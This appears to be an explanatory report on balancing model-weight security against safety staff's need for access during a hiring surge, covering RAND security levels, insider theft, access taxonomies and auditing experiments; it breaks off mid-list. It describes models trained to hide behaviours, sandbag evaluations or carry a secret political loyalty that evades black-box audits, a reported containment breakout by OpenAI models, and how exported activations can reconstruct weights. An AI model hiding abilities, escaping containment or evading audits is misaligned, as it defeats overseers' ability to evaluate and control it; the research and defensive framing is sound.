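# Model weight security and access for safety staff during a surge

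## Why protecting model weights limits who can do safety work

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, limit which of their employees can access a trained model. These limits make it harder for spies, criminals and dishonest staff to steal the model. They also slow down safety staff, who find out whether a model is dangerous and try to make it less so, because much of that work requires direct access to the model. A company can tolerate some delay in ordinary times, but delay does more harm during a surge, a rapid increase in safety staff over weeks or months to meet a crisis.

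### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, repeatedly multiplies them by the weights and adds the results, and then turns the final numbers back into text. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the output is good. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone who has the files and enough computers can run the model.

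Copying those files costs very little compared with making them. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, but this is a far smaller secret than the weights and the thief may be able to infer it from them.

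The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A company that serves a model over the internet can block a request, log it or close the account. It can also train the model to refuse, but someone who has the weights can undo that with further training. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk, Jeffrey described how his nonprofit, Palisade Research, stripped the safety training out of Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was not very capable even then. He worried about later models and about who would have them, since a group under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to be careful with it.

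The theft of model weights cannot be reversed. A company can change a stolen password, but it cannot change weights that are already on someone else's disk. It may not even notice the theft, because the original files stay where they were. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024.

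### How people become routes to the weights

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a developer's systems, including employees, contractors and embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within the company. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, several of which involve insiders. An attacker can bribe an employee or threaten the employee's family. An intelligence service can train someone for years and help them become a strong candidate for a sensitive job. An attacker can also steal an employee's password or take over their laptop without the employee's help, and the company's systems then cannot easily distinguish the attacker from the employee. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, which RAND describes, the attacker got in through a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

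An employee who cooperates with an attacker may not know who is asking. RAND notes that an attacker can pose as anyone and fit the story to the employee's beliefs, such as the belief that AI progress should be slower. That view is presumably more common among safety staff than among their colleagues, so meaning well is not a good enough reason to treat safety staff as a lower risk.

Every extra person with access adds some risk, even if each of them is very trustworthy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each authorised person has a one in a thousand chance per year of becoming a route through which the weights are stolen, independently of the others. With n people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 5% for 50 people and 39% for 500. The true figure must be very different for someone who can copy the files and someone who can only send the model questions,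 but the number of people matters a great deal under almost any figure.

Recent cases show that insiders do steal from AI developers. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of taking more than two thousand pages of confidential AI documents, which he had uploaded to his personal cloud account while he worked there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). xAI, which develops the Grok models, alleged in a lawsuit that one of its first engineers stole trade secrets to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, a charge that is unproven. The court filing also alleges that he used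 an in-house AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

Researchers took the bugging case as a reason for tighter controls on what employees can see (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*). AI labs now hire from US intelligence to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But the Google and OpenAI cases are only indirect evidence about the theft of weights. The Google engineer took documents about chips and data-centre software, and the OpenAI charge is about conversations. Weights run to terabytes, which makes them harder to steal unnoticed than a few thousand pages.

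RAND grades the protection of weights on five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker a system can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 stops most professional attackers looking for easy targets, SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, and one of its critical measures is cutting the number of people with authorised access.

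Theft by people is a different problem from containment, which means keeping a misbehaving model inside the systems where it should run. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (2026) noted that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This can happen without anyone stealing weights. Some controls, such as isolated networks, activity logs and caps on how much data can leave, help with both problems. But authorising fewer employees doesn't stop a model from exploiting a flaw in its test environment, and it may leave fewer people to notice. Containment failures matter for staff access mainly because they can set off a surge.

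### What safety staff do with a model

Safety staff evaluate a model by measuring what it can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can plan a cyberattack. They red-team it, attacking its safeguards as a malicious user would. Once the model is in use, they monitor its inputs and outputs for misuse and odd behaviour. When they find a fault, they retrain the model or train a variant to test a fix. Some also inspect the model's internals, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, to find causes of its behaviour that are not visible in the answer.

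Testing models for dangerous abilities has become harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. One response is to look inside the model, which takes deeper access than asking it questions.

There are four kinds of access to a model, and a fifth kind that concerns the knowledge around it.

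| Kind of access | What it allows | An ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Sending inputs and reading outputs, possibly with safeguards switched off | Asking for help with a phishing email and noting whether the model refuses |
| Fine-tuning access | Starting further training through a service, without receiving the weights | Submitting 500 corrected answers and testing the model that results |
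| Internals access | Reading or changing activations (the intermediate numbers) or gradients (which show how a small change in each number would alter the result) while the model runs | Recording the activations while the model gives a false answer |
| Raw weight access | Reading or copying the files that hold the weights | Moving the files to a new server |
| Context access | Seeing the code, documents and discussions needed to understand a model and a project | Looking up why colleagues stopped last week's training run |

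With interface access, a developer lets people query a model, fine-tune it and access its internals through a service, without giving them the weights. RAND observed that most uses of weights do not require free read access to the files, so much safety work can in principle be done without it.

Newcomers can do little without context access. It exposes no weights, but it does expose other secrets, which are as useful to a spy as to a new safety researcher. NDTV, citing people familiar with OpenAI's practices, reported that anyone who could open the company's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects.

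### Why new staff are slow to help

Frederick Brooks managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s. It was late and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he drew a lesson from that experience that he called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

New people need ramp-up time between getting access and doing useful work. Experienced colleagues have to train them, and do less of their own work meanwhile. A larger team also needs more coordination. If everyone in a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 communication paths, so doubling a team from ten people to twenty increases the paths from 45 to 190.

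In Brooks's example, three programmers have four months to do twelve person-months of work. After two months they have finished only the work planned for the first, so nine person-months remain. The manager adds two people, and one of the three veterans spends the third month training them. The team therefore completes only two person-months of work that month, leaving seven for five people to do in the last month. Brooks concluded that the project ends up just as late as if nobody had joined. Counting only the training time, that is slightly too pessimistic, because the original three would finish at month 5, while the enlarged team would need another 1.4 months and finish at month 4.4. The rest of the delay must come from dividing up the work again and from longer testing, which Brooks mentions but does not quantify.

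Access delay comes on top of ramp-up time. Take the same project, leave out the re-division and the extra testing, and make the two newcomers wait for access before their training can begin:

| Staffing after month 2 | Project finishes at |
|---|---|
| No new staff | 5.0 months |
| Two people, no wait for access | 4.4 months |
| Two people, one month's wait | 4.8 months |
| Two people, two months' wait | 5.2 months |

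With a two-month wait, the newcomers make the project finish later than it would have without them, because they take up a veteran's time when little work is left to share. The calculation assumes they learn nothing while they wait. If they can read documentation in the meantime, some of the ramp-up overlaps with the delay, but reading it requires context access, which the same rules may also restrict.

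Many software engineers think Brooks overstated his case. In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, McConnell (1999) argued that the law holds only in the last phase of a project. He argued that late projects usually have much longer to run than their managers believe, so new staff have time to become useful. He also thought it absurd that new staff would need a month's training to catch up on two months' work. A critic in *Communications of the ACM* accepts the law only as a description of badly managed projects, where people join and nobody adapts the organisation.

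Brooks's IBM project gave every programmer all the documentation, more than 10,000 pages. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) conceded that programmers work best when shielded from the internals of parts that are not theirs. Dividing work this clearly also means that fewer pairs of people have to talk, so n(n − 1)/2 is better read as an upper limit on the number of pairs than as a forecast.

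The objections carry over to safety work up to a point. Fifty red-teamers can attack a model separately with little need to consult each other, but people repairing a training process need to consult each other more. McConnell's case for adding people also depends on having enough time left for them to become productive. A surge has weeks or months, and every week spent on vetting (checks on a person's background, finances and foreign ties) or waiting for permissions reduces that time. In the *Notes and References* to his 1975 book, Brooks cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of 30 percent a year. This is one person's estimate from half a century ago, but a team that doubles in two months far exceeds it.

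### The conflict

A developer most wants extra safety staff when its model's weights are most worth stealing, because both follow from what the model can do. If tests show that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks, for example, its weights become more valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and the developer needs more people to test the safeguards, watch for misuse and retrain the model. The head of security will then want fewer people with access to the weights and more time to check each one, while the head of safety wants more people quickly. Rushed hiring may also help an attacker, since a planted candidate is probably harder to spot among fifty hires in a month than among two.

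AI companies tend to choose speed when it conflicts with security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by NDTV, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. He was talking about commercial pressure, but a safety emergency creates the same pressure to relax access rules and makes relaxing them much easier to justify.

How much weight security limits safety work depends on how few people can have access, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about that. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND itself thought that more constrained interfaces to the weights can ease the trade-off significantly. That seems right for people who only have to use the model, but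 such interfaces do not shorten ramp-up time or determine how much of the surrounding code and discussion a newcomer may see.

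## Matching each safety task to the least access it needs

An access plan starts with a list of the safety tasks a developer needs done. For each task, the planner looks for the least access that lets someone do it well. The quality of the work matters here because people can do almost any safety task badly with query access alone.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, split an access decision into which part of the model people can access, what they may do with it, and which group may do it. Starting with the task, rather than with the company's existing teams and job titles, settles what people must be able to do. The group is then whoever does that task this month.

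| Task | Least access for doing it well | What one step lower costs | Will a weaker or open-weight model serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Query access with safeguards off, plus fine-tuning access if the model may hide abilities. Context: system prompt, tools, earlier results | Without fine-tuning, a model that underperforms on purpose looks safe | For building the tests, yes. For the result, no |
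| Red-teaming | Query access with safeguards on and off. Context: how the filters work, known weaknesses | Without the context, testers rediscover known holes and miss subtle ones | For practice, yes. Each model's own safeguards still need testing |
| Monitoring of internal use | Context access to usage logs, and no access to the model | People who see only flagged extracts miss patterns spread over many sessions | For training new monitors |
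| Incident investigation | Context access to logs, code and settings, plus query access to the exact version involved | Without that version, investigators cannot re-run what happened | For rehearsals only |
| Safety fine-tuning | Fine-tuning access. Context: training data, test results | Staff can write training examples but cannot see their effect | For developing the method, yes. For the final training, no |
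| Training deliberately flawed test models | Fine-tuning access, usually to an older or open-weight model | Telling a model in the prompt to act flawed imitates a trained flaw poorly | Usually yes |
| Interpretability (studying a model's internals) | Internals access, with freedom to run one's own code | Researchers have to guess at causes from outputs | For developing methods, yes. For findings about the new model, no |
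| Work on the training code | Context access to the code, plus a small model to run it on. Raw weight access for the few who repair full-scale runs | Faults that appear only at full scale go unrepaired | A small in-house model, mostly yes. An open-weight model, rarely |

The rows on evaluation, red-teaming, flawed test models and interpretability draw on published research. The others are inferences from what the work involves, and a developer should check them against its own systems. Staff who do monitoring never need access to the model, but the logs they read contain whatever colleagues typed into it, including unreleased code and plans. They can therefore have some of the most revealing context access in the company.

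### How researchers rank access for outsiders

Two 2026 frameworks rank kinds of access, both for outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give these evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) aims to fill this gap with a taxonomy that separates access to the model, information about it and time to work, then combines them into three levels. To build it, the researchers surveyed public evaluation reports, standards and research on open-weight models for forms of access, then sorted these using earlier literature and expert discussions.

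| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training and with filters off; the model's written reasoning | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each output and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and internal evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
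| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom objective and direct access to the filters | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

A service can provide everything in the AL3 row, the deepest level, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues still rate AL3's "white-box" model access as the riskiest, because someone who sees enough activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Even output probabilities can reveal details of the architecture. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 today.

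Charnock and colleagues had only public information about what companies grant, so actual practice may differ from their levels. The time column differs most from the practice they found. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is of little use to people who have no time to read it. The same applies to a new employee in the second week of a surge.

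*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), concentrates on the security risks. It draws on consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, held mainly through three online workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project. The paper's matrix sets seven types of access against eight risks, such as model theft, tampering and stolen passwords. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that type of access, and "low" means the access contributes only indirectly.

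Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access. It scores "high" for tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, using it to do harm, and access that continues after it should have ended. Reading the internals scores "high" for theft and accidental exposure. Access to training data scores "high" for accidental exposure and for helping a rival rebuild the model's capabilities. Query access and evaluation results carry the lowest overall risk, but still some. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and base them largely on expert judgement, because few companies disclose incidents.

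The matrix wrongly treats reading activations and reading weights as a single type of access, and its "high" rating for theft comes from the possibility of copying the weights directly. A researcher who views activations through a service cannot simply copy the files, so a developer that applied the rating as it stands would restrict interpretability staff far more than the risk justifies.

### What carries over to new employees

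Kembery and colleagues noted that research on model access had neglected people inside the companies. A given technique needs the same access whether an employee or an outside researcher uses it (reading activations requires internals access in both cases), but the risk ratings apply less well to employees.

Write access is probably more dangerous for an employee to have than for an outside evaluator. An evaluator would normally fine-tune a separate copy that the developer later discards, whereas an employee may be changing the model that customers will use. Access that outlasts its purpose is also a bigger problem among staff, because an evaluator's contract has an end date, while employees tend to collect permissions as they move between projects.

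Employees and outsiders differ most in how they get context about the model. Outsiders have to negotiate for information and receive it document by document. An employee can pick it up by joining a chat channel or opening the code, so a new hire with only query access may know more about the model than an evaluator at AL3. Neither framework has a category for overheard discussions and shared code.

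Some of the ratings are too strict for employees. Hurel and colleagues rate query access "high" for bypassing safeguards, but a red-teamer's job is to find those bypasses. The danger comes mostly from who can read the write-ups. An employer can also control its staff's laptops and supervise them daily, but it cannot do this with an evaluator at another organisation.

### What deeper access adds

Charnock and colleagues argue that white-box access gives the most accurate evaluations, because testers can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs. Recent experiments support this less clearly than one might expect.

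*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 specially trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight Meta model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained further not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each version with various tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the investigated model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

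No tool that read or changed activations did as well. On the models that were easiest to audit, such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features people can interpret. With chat alone, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. The autoencoder raised that to 8, while two tools that only queried the model raised it to 15.

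The best tools did need more than a chat window. The person or agent using them must be able to write the start of the model's reply or prompt the model outside the chat format. This access exposes no more of the weights than ordinary querying does, so a developer should offer it to every evaluator before it debates access to the model's internals.

The results are weaker evidence about what skilled people could do. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it often ignored good evidence or misread it. An experienced interpretability researcher might learn more from the same activations. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow additional training, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops by itself.

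Fine-tuning access gave better results in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which studied sandbagging, where models hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to work out which. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models and examining their activations, the second team classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

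Linear probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in the activations, did better than questioning alone, but they also raised false alarms over harmless habits that the first team had planted, such as overusing double negatives. Training on a single correct worked answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It was a poor way to identify them, though, because it sometimes improved honest models too. A capability evaluator can accept this, because learning what the model can do matters more than learning whether it was hiding the ability.

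Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance deliberately trained into a model may be easier to undo than sandbagging the model develops on its own. Still, both studies are evidence against the idea that each deeper kind of access produces better results. In a surge, most new evaluators will gain more from good query tools and fine-tuning access than from activations they have not learned to interpret.

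### When another model will do

Both experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, so the researchers could build flawed models, remove safety training and read every activation without a developer's permission. New staff can do the same on their first day. If they build tests on an open-weight model while they wait for access to the restricted one, they can run those tests on it as soon as they get access and spend less of the critical weeks getting up to speed.

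Results from a substitute model may not hold for the new model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which worked on one kind of flawed model often failed on another, even though all the models came from the same base model. A method that works on Llama may fail on a much larger model trained differently. Capability evaluations are meant to find out what the new model can do that earlier ones could not, and testers cannot learn that from a weaker model.

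Many open-weight releases leave out the training data or the full code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), so new staff cannot use them to practise tracing a fault back to the data that caused it, or to learn the developer's own training system. An older in-house model is better for both tasks. Its weights are worth less to a thief than a newer model's, but working with it exposes the company's code and methods, so it needs stricter control than a public download.

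### Interpretability and training code

The claim that most newcomers never need raw weight access looks right. In the task table, only some of the work on training code calls for it, which fits RAND's observation that most uses of weights do not require free read access. The claim depends on two assumptions. The first is that the developer already runs services for fine-tuning and internals access. Without them, loading the files may be the only way to fine-tune a model, and a newcomer then gets raw weight access for a job that does not need it. The second is an ordinary mix of staff. A developer that mainly needs training engineers will have to make many more exceptions.

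Interpretability is a hard case because it produces so much data. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer for each token, stored at two bytes each, would produce 2 megabytes per token, or 2 terabytes for a million tokens of text. A trillion weights, also stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes as well. If researchers may export their activations, a security team that looks for transfers the size of the weights cannot distinguish legitimate research from weight theft.

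Activations can also reveal the weights. Much of a model's calculation consists of multiplying a list of activations x by a grid of weights W to get y = Wx. Someone who records enough inputs and outputs can recover W. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix X and the outputs are the columns of Y, then W = YX⁻¹, apart from rounding. For a grid 10,000 wide, 10,000 suitable tokens would be enough. Unlimited export of activations from both sides of the multiplication therefore amounts to raw weight access. However, the thief has to export about as many numbers as the grid contains, so an outbound limit (a cap on how much data can leave in a given time) also slows this kind of theft.

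Keeping the activations inside the protected system solves both problems. Researchers send their code to the system, and only small results such as charts and scores come out. Even people who study the weights directly, for example by comparing them before and after training, can work this way. But the system has to run code that researchers write themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues had to revise their interpretability tools repeatedly before the output was usable, and a service with a fixed menu of functions would have prevented those revisions. Interpretability staff can do without raw weight access if they have a secure research environment that runs their own code, though the engineers who build that environment probably still need it.

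Access is harder to limit for people who work on training code. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the code splits the weights across thousands of chips, passes results between them and regularly saves complete copies in case of a crash. Anyone who can change this code on a live run can add a line that sends a copy elsewhere, so an interface cannot keep the weights from them. A developer should count these people as having raw weight access even if they are not on the list of people allowed to open the files.

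Few newcomers need to start with raw weight access. They can write and test changes on a small model, or on a full-size one filled with random numbers. Random weights take up as much memory and cause as much network traffic as real ones, so many crashes and slowdowns will still appear, and a thief gains nothing by copying them. Faults that depend on what the model has learned, such as training that becomes unstable after several weeks, will not appear. A full-size test also ties up as many chips as the real model would. An experienced colleague then reviews each change and applies it to the live run. This keeps the number of people with raw weight access small but, as Brooks would have predicted, takes up that colleague's time.

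### Common errors in access lists

Job titles are a poor guide to how much access someone needs. An interpretability researcher who spends the surge reading usage logs does not need access to activations, while a red-teamer testing whether fine-tuning removes the safeguards needs more than the usual query access. Permissions tied to a title can also outlast the task. Hurel and colleagues found that leftover access worsens the other risks at every access level. A better access entry names the person, task, model version, kind of access and end date.

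Another error is to list a task as "query only" when it also needs context access. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to secretly serve one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved normally. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it.

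Auditors with only query access would have reported that these models were fine. Five questioning techniques never detected the behaviour on any model, even when the auditors knew what kind of situation triggered it. Once they knew which politician to ask about, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time on one model and less often on the others. But an AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of it, although with more false alarms at that level.

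A random sample of a hundred documents from a huge training set would almost certainly miss a small number of planted ones. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which around 250 were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. Someone therefore has to scan the whole set, but this conflicts with the "high" rating that Hurel and colleagues give to training data, because people who can read all of it learn a good deal about how to rebuild the model.

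A developer can often supply the context without handing over the documents. It can run the monitor over the full training set itself and show auditors only the flagged passages. Sometimes a single answer is enough. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI confirmed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a confirmation lets evaluators check their work without seeing the developer's results.

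## What each security level asks of the people inside

A new employee may wait weeks for access, even when a task needs only modest access. The wait depends largely on the security level the developer is aiming for. RAND's levels cover details ranging from passwords to air conditioners, but four things matter most for staff: how many people may have access, who approves it, what the company monitors, and which work has to happen on isolated machines.

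RAND offers its measures as rough benchmarks and gives no figures for how quickly newcomers get started, so the last column of this table is inferred from the measures.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main demands on staff | A newcomer's first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access by role, a log of who opens the weights, basic security training | Starts work within days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a physical security key for sensitive actions, regular training and fake phishing emails | Starts within days, with the same access as the rest of the team |
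| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Background checks, screening every six months for people with weight access, approved interfaces only, caps on numbers, a second person's approval | Can query the model early, but may wait for checks or a free place before going deeper |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | A reliability programme for people with direct access, a day's wait for some code changes, approved software only, no phones or laptops near the weights | Spends much of the month on checks and on learning the approved tools |
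| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Work on the weights in person, on an isolated network, never alone | Probably does not work on the weights at all, unless vetted before joining |

### SL1 to SL3

At SL1, a company gives access to the weights only to relevant groups of employees and logs who opens them. It trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company devices. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops. Staff use a physical security key for sensitive actions, and must use it again if more than about a minute has passed since they last did. The company records these actions in a log that nobody can edit. The whole development team can still have access, so a newcomer soon gets the same access as their colleagues.

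The measures at SL2 do little to stop a dishonest employee, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 can add safety staff quickly partly because it accepts this risk.

At SL3, even authorised staff may no longer read the weight files directly. RAND describes three other ways for them to do research with the weights. They can use services that the security team has checked, such as one for fine-tuning. They can run any code they like on a system that limits how much data comes out. Or they can work in a room with no outside connections, where they can do anything with the weights but cannot carry storage devices in or out.

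RAND limits the output-limited system to 100 people, the isolated room to 50, and the ability to copy the weights to 20. These caps are rough, since the same report elsewhere uses 50 accounts as its example for the output-limited system. RAND gives no number for the checked services, but it restricts the more flexible ones to people with a concrete need. It doesn't set aside any of the 100 places for safety staff. If engineers who improve the model have already taken most of them, the rest will run out quickly in a surge, so a developer should reserve some in advance.

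Approvals also take longer. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions beforehand, which RAND admits may cause significant delay. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any copying of the full weights. Permissions expire unless renewed, which keeps employees from accumulating access as they change projects.

The company's software monitors for unusual activity, such as a sudden jump in the amount of data someone receives, and its security staff check samples by hand. Colleagues are part of the monitoring too. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Relying on colleagues probably works less well in a surge, because nobody has known the newcomers long enough to notice a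 change.

SL3 also causes problems for interpretability staff. Popular debugging and interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights, so RAND warns that existing ways of working with it satisfy none of the three alternatives. A researcher who is expert in these tools may first have to learn the company's replacements, which adds to ramp-up time even if the company grants access on the first day.

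### SL4 and SL5

RAND's SL4 includes two programmes against insider threats. The first covers everyone who can use the company's network or see its code. The second covers people with direct access to the weights. It is modelled on the US military's programme for judging whether people are reliable enough to work with nuclear weapons, and includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

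Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours. Without this rule, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a malicious change from one and approve it from the other overnight. The wait gives other people time to see the change and block it. It also means a newcomer fixing a small mistake in that code waits at least a day for each attempt.

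Monitoring becomes much stricter at SL4. The security team keeps a short list of well-understood uses of the protected system, and someone has to investigate an alert whenever anything outside the list happens. This suits a service that does the same thing for customers millions of times, but safety research often involves doing something new to a model, so fifty newcomers would produce a lot of alerts. Staff can also only run software that has passed a security review, and RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail it because they depend on so many other programs.

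Third parties are never allowed access to the weights or to the protected system that holds them. Embedded evaluators presumably count as third parties, though RAND does not discuss them. They could still query the model through a service, but a developer that has promised them deeper access would have to effectively make them employees or break the rule.

At SL5, people who need direct access to the weights work on a completely isolated network, in person and with another authorised person present. RAND expects some interpretability research to be done this way. Taking any information out requires several approvals and should be rare. The company may not relax the rules even to repair a critical fault, so it can't, for example, connect an outside device to find the cause. This is a severe rule for a surge, when people will have good reasons to ask for exceptions.

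The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They disagreed most about the measures that most reduce productivity and collaboration. The case for the strictest staff rules is therefore weakest where those rules do the most harm to safety work, and a developer should not adopt them just because they appear at a higher level.

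### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea of SL5 into much more detailed rules. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group of about a hundred people includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take a long time to prepare. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

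The attacker in the draft is equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for building their successors than for serving customers. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the company's research and code as well as the weights.

All work on the protected models happens on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. The network can link several sites, including ordinary city offices, through encrypted lines, but every machine on it must be in a Red Zone, a windowless, soundproof and radio-shielded area built largely to US government rules for handling secret intelligence. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, and there are no cameras, microphones or video calls.

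Smaller isolated systems inside this network, called Weight Enclaves, hold the weights. Any training, fine-tuning, running of the model or interpretability work that needs direct access to the weights happens there. Hardware at the boundary caps how much data can leave. No program may run in an enclave until the company has tested it and signed it cryptographically, which lets the chips check that nobody has altered it since it was approved. Most researchers normally explore a model by writing and running code interactively, but staff may not do this inside an enclave.

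The rest of the air-gapped network is less strict. Staff, and AI systems doing research, can try out code there without a full human review, as long as the code runs in a confined environment. They can use less sensitive models but not the protected weights.

Every job has one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Holders of each level accept these obligations, in addition to those of the levels below:

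| Sensitivity level | Added obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Accept two-person approval for critical operations and give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving the company |

Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest levels to close observation of what SenL-5 staff do on protected systems. The company rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Both intervals are longer than the six months in RAND's SL3. A warning sign from monitoring can also trigger a new check at any time.

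### Who can enter the room

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 holder with them continuously, and the company logs what they do. At least two authorised people must be in the zone at all times, a rule known as two-person integrity.

The escort rule may be the most burdensome staff rule in the draft. It applies to the server room and to every desk from which someone can use the air-gapped network. Suppose a surge brings in 40 researchers without SenL-5 clearance and one escort can watch five of them (an invented ratio, since the draft gives none). Eight people with SenL-5 clearance would then spend their whole day as escorts, and they are likely to be some of the company's most trusted and useful people.

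The company could instead clear every researcher to SenL-5, but that would take longer and give hundreds of people a clearance level intended for a few custodians. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues needs to separate entry to a research office from entry to a room that holds weights, or it will be very hard to use in a surge.

In the meantime, newcomers can work in a Black Zone, an area with no network path to anything protected. They can build tests there on open-weight models without an escort, even if the Black Zone is in the same building.

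### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a new interpretability researcher wants to know whether a pattern in a protected model's activations shows when the model is lying. Under the draft, she would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company assigns a sensitivity level to her job, screens her and has her sign the agreements for that level. It may let her start before the screening ends, but only with extra controls.
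2. She leaves her phone outside the Red Zone and enters through a small space between two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind her. Unless she holds SenL-5, an escort stays with her.
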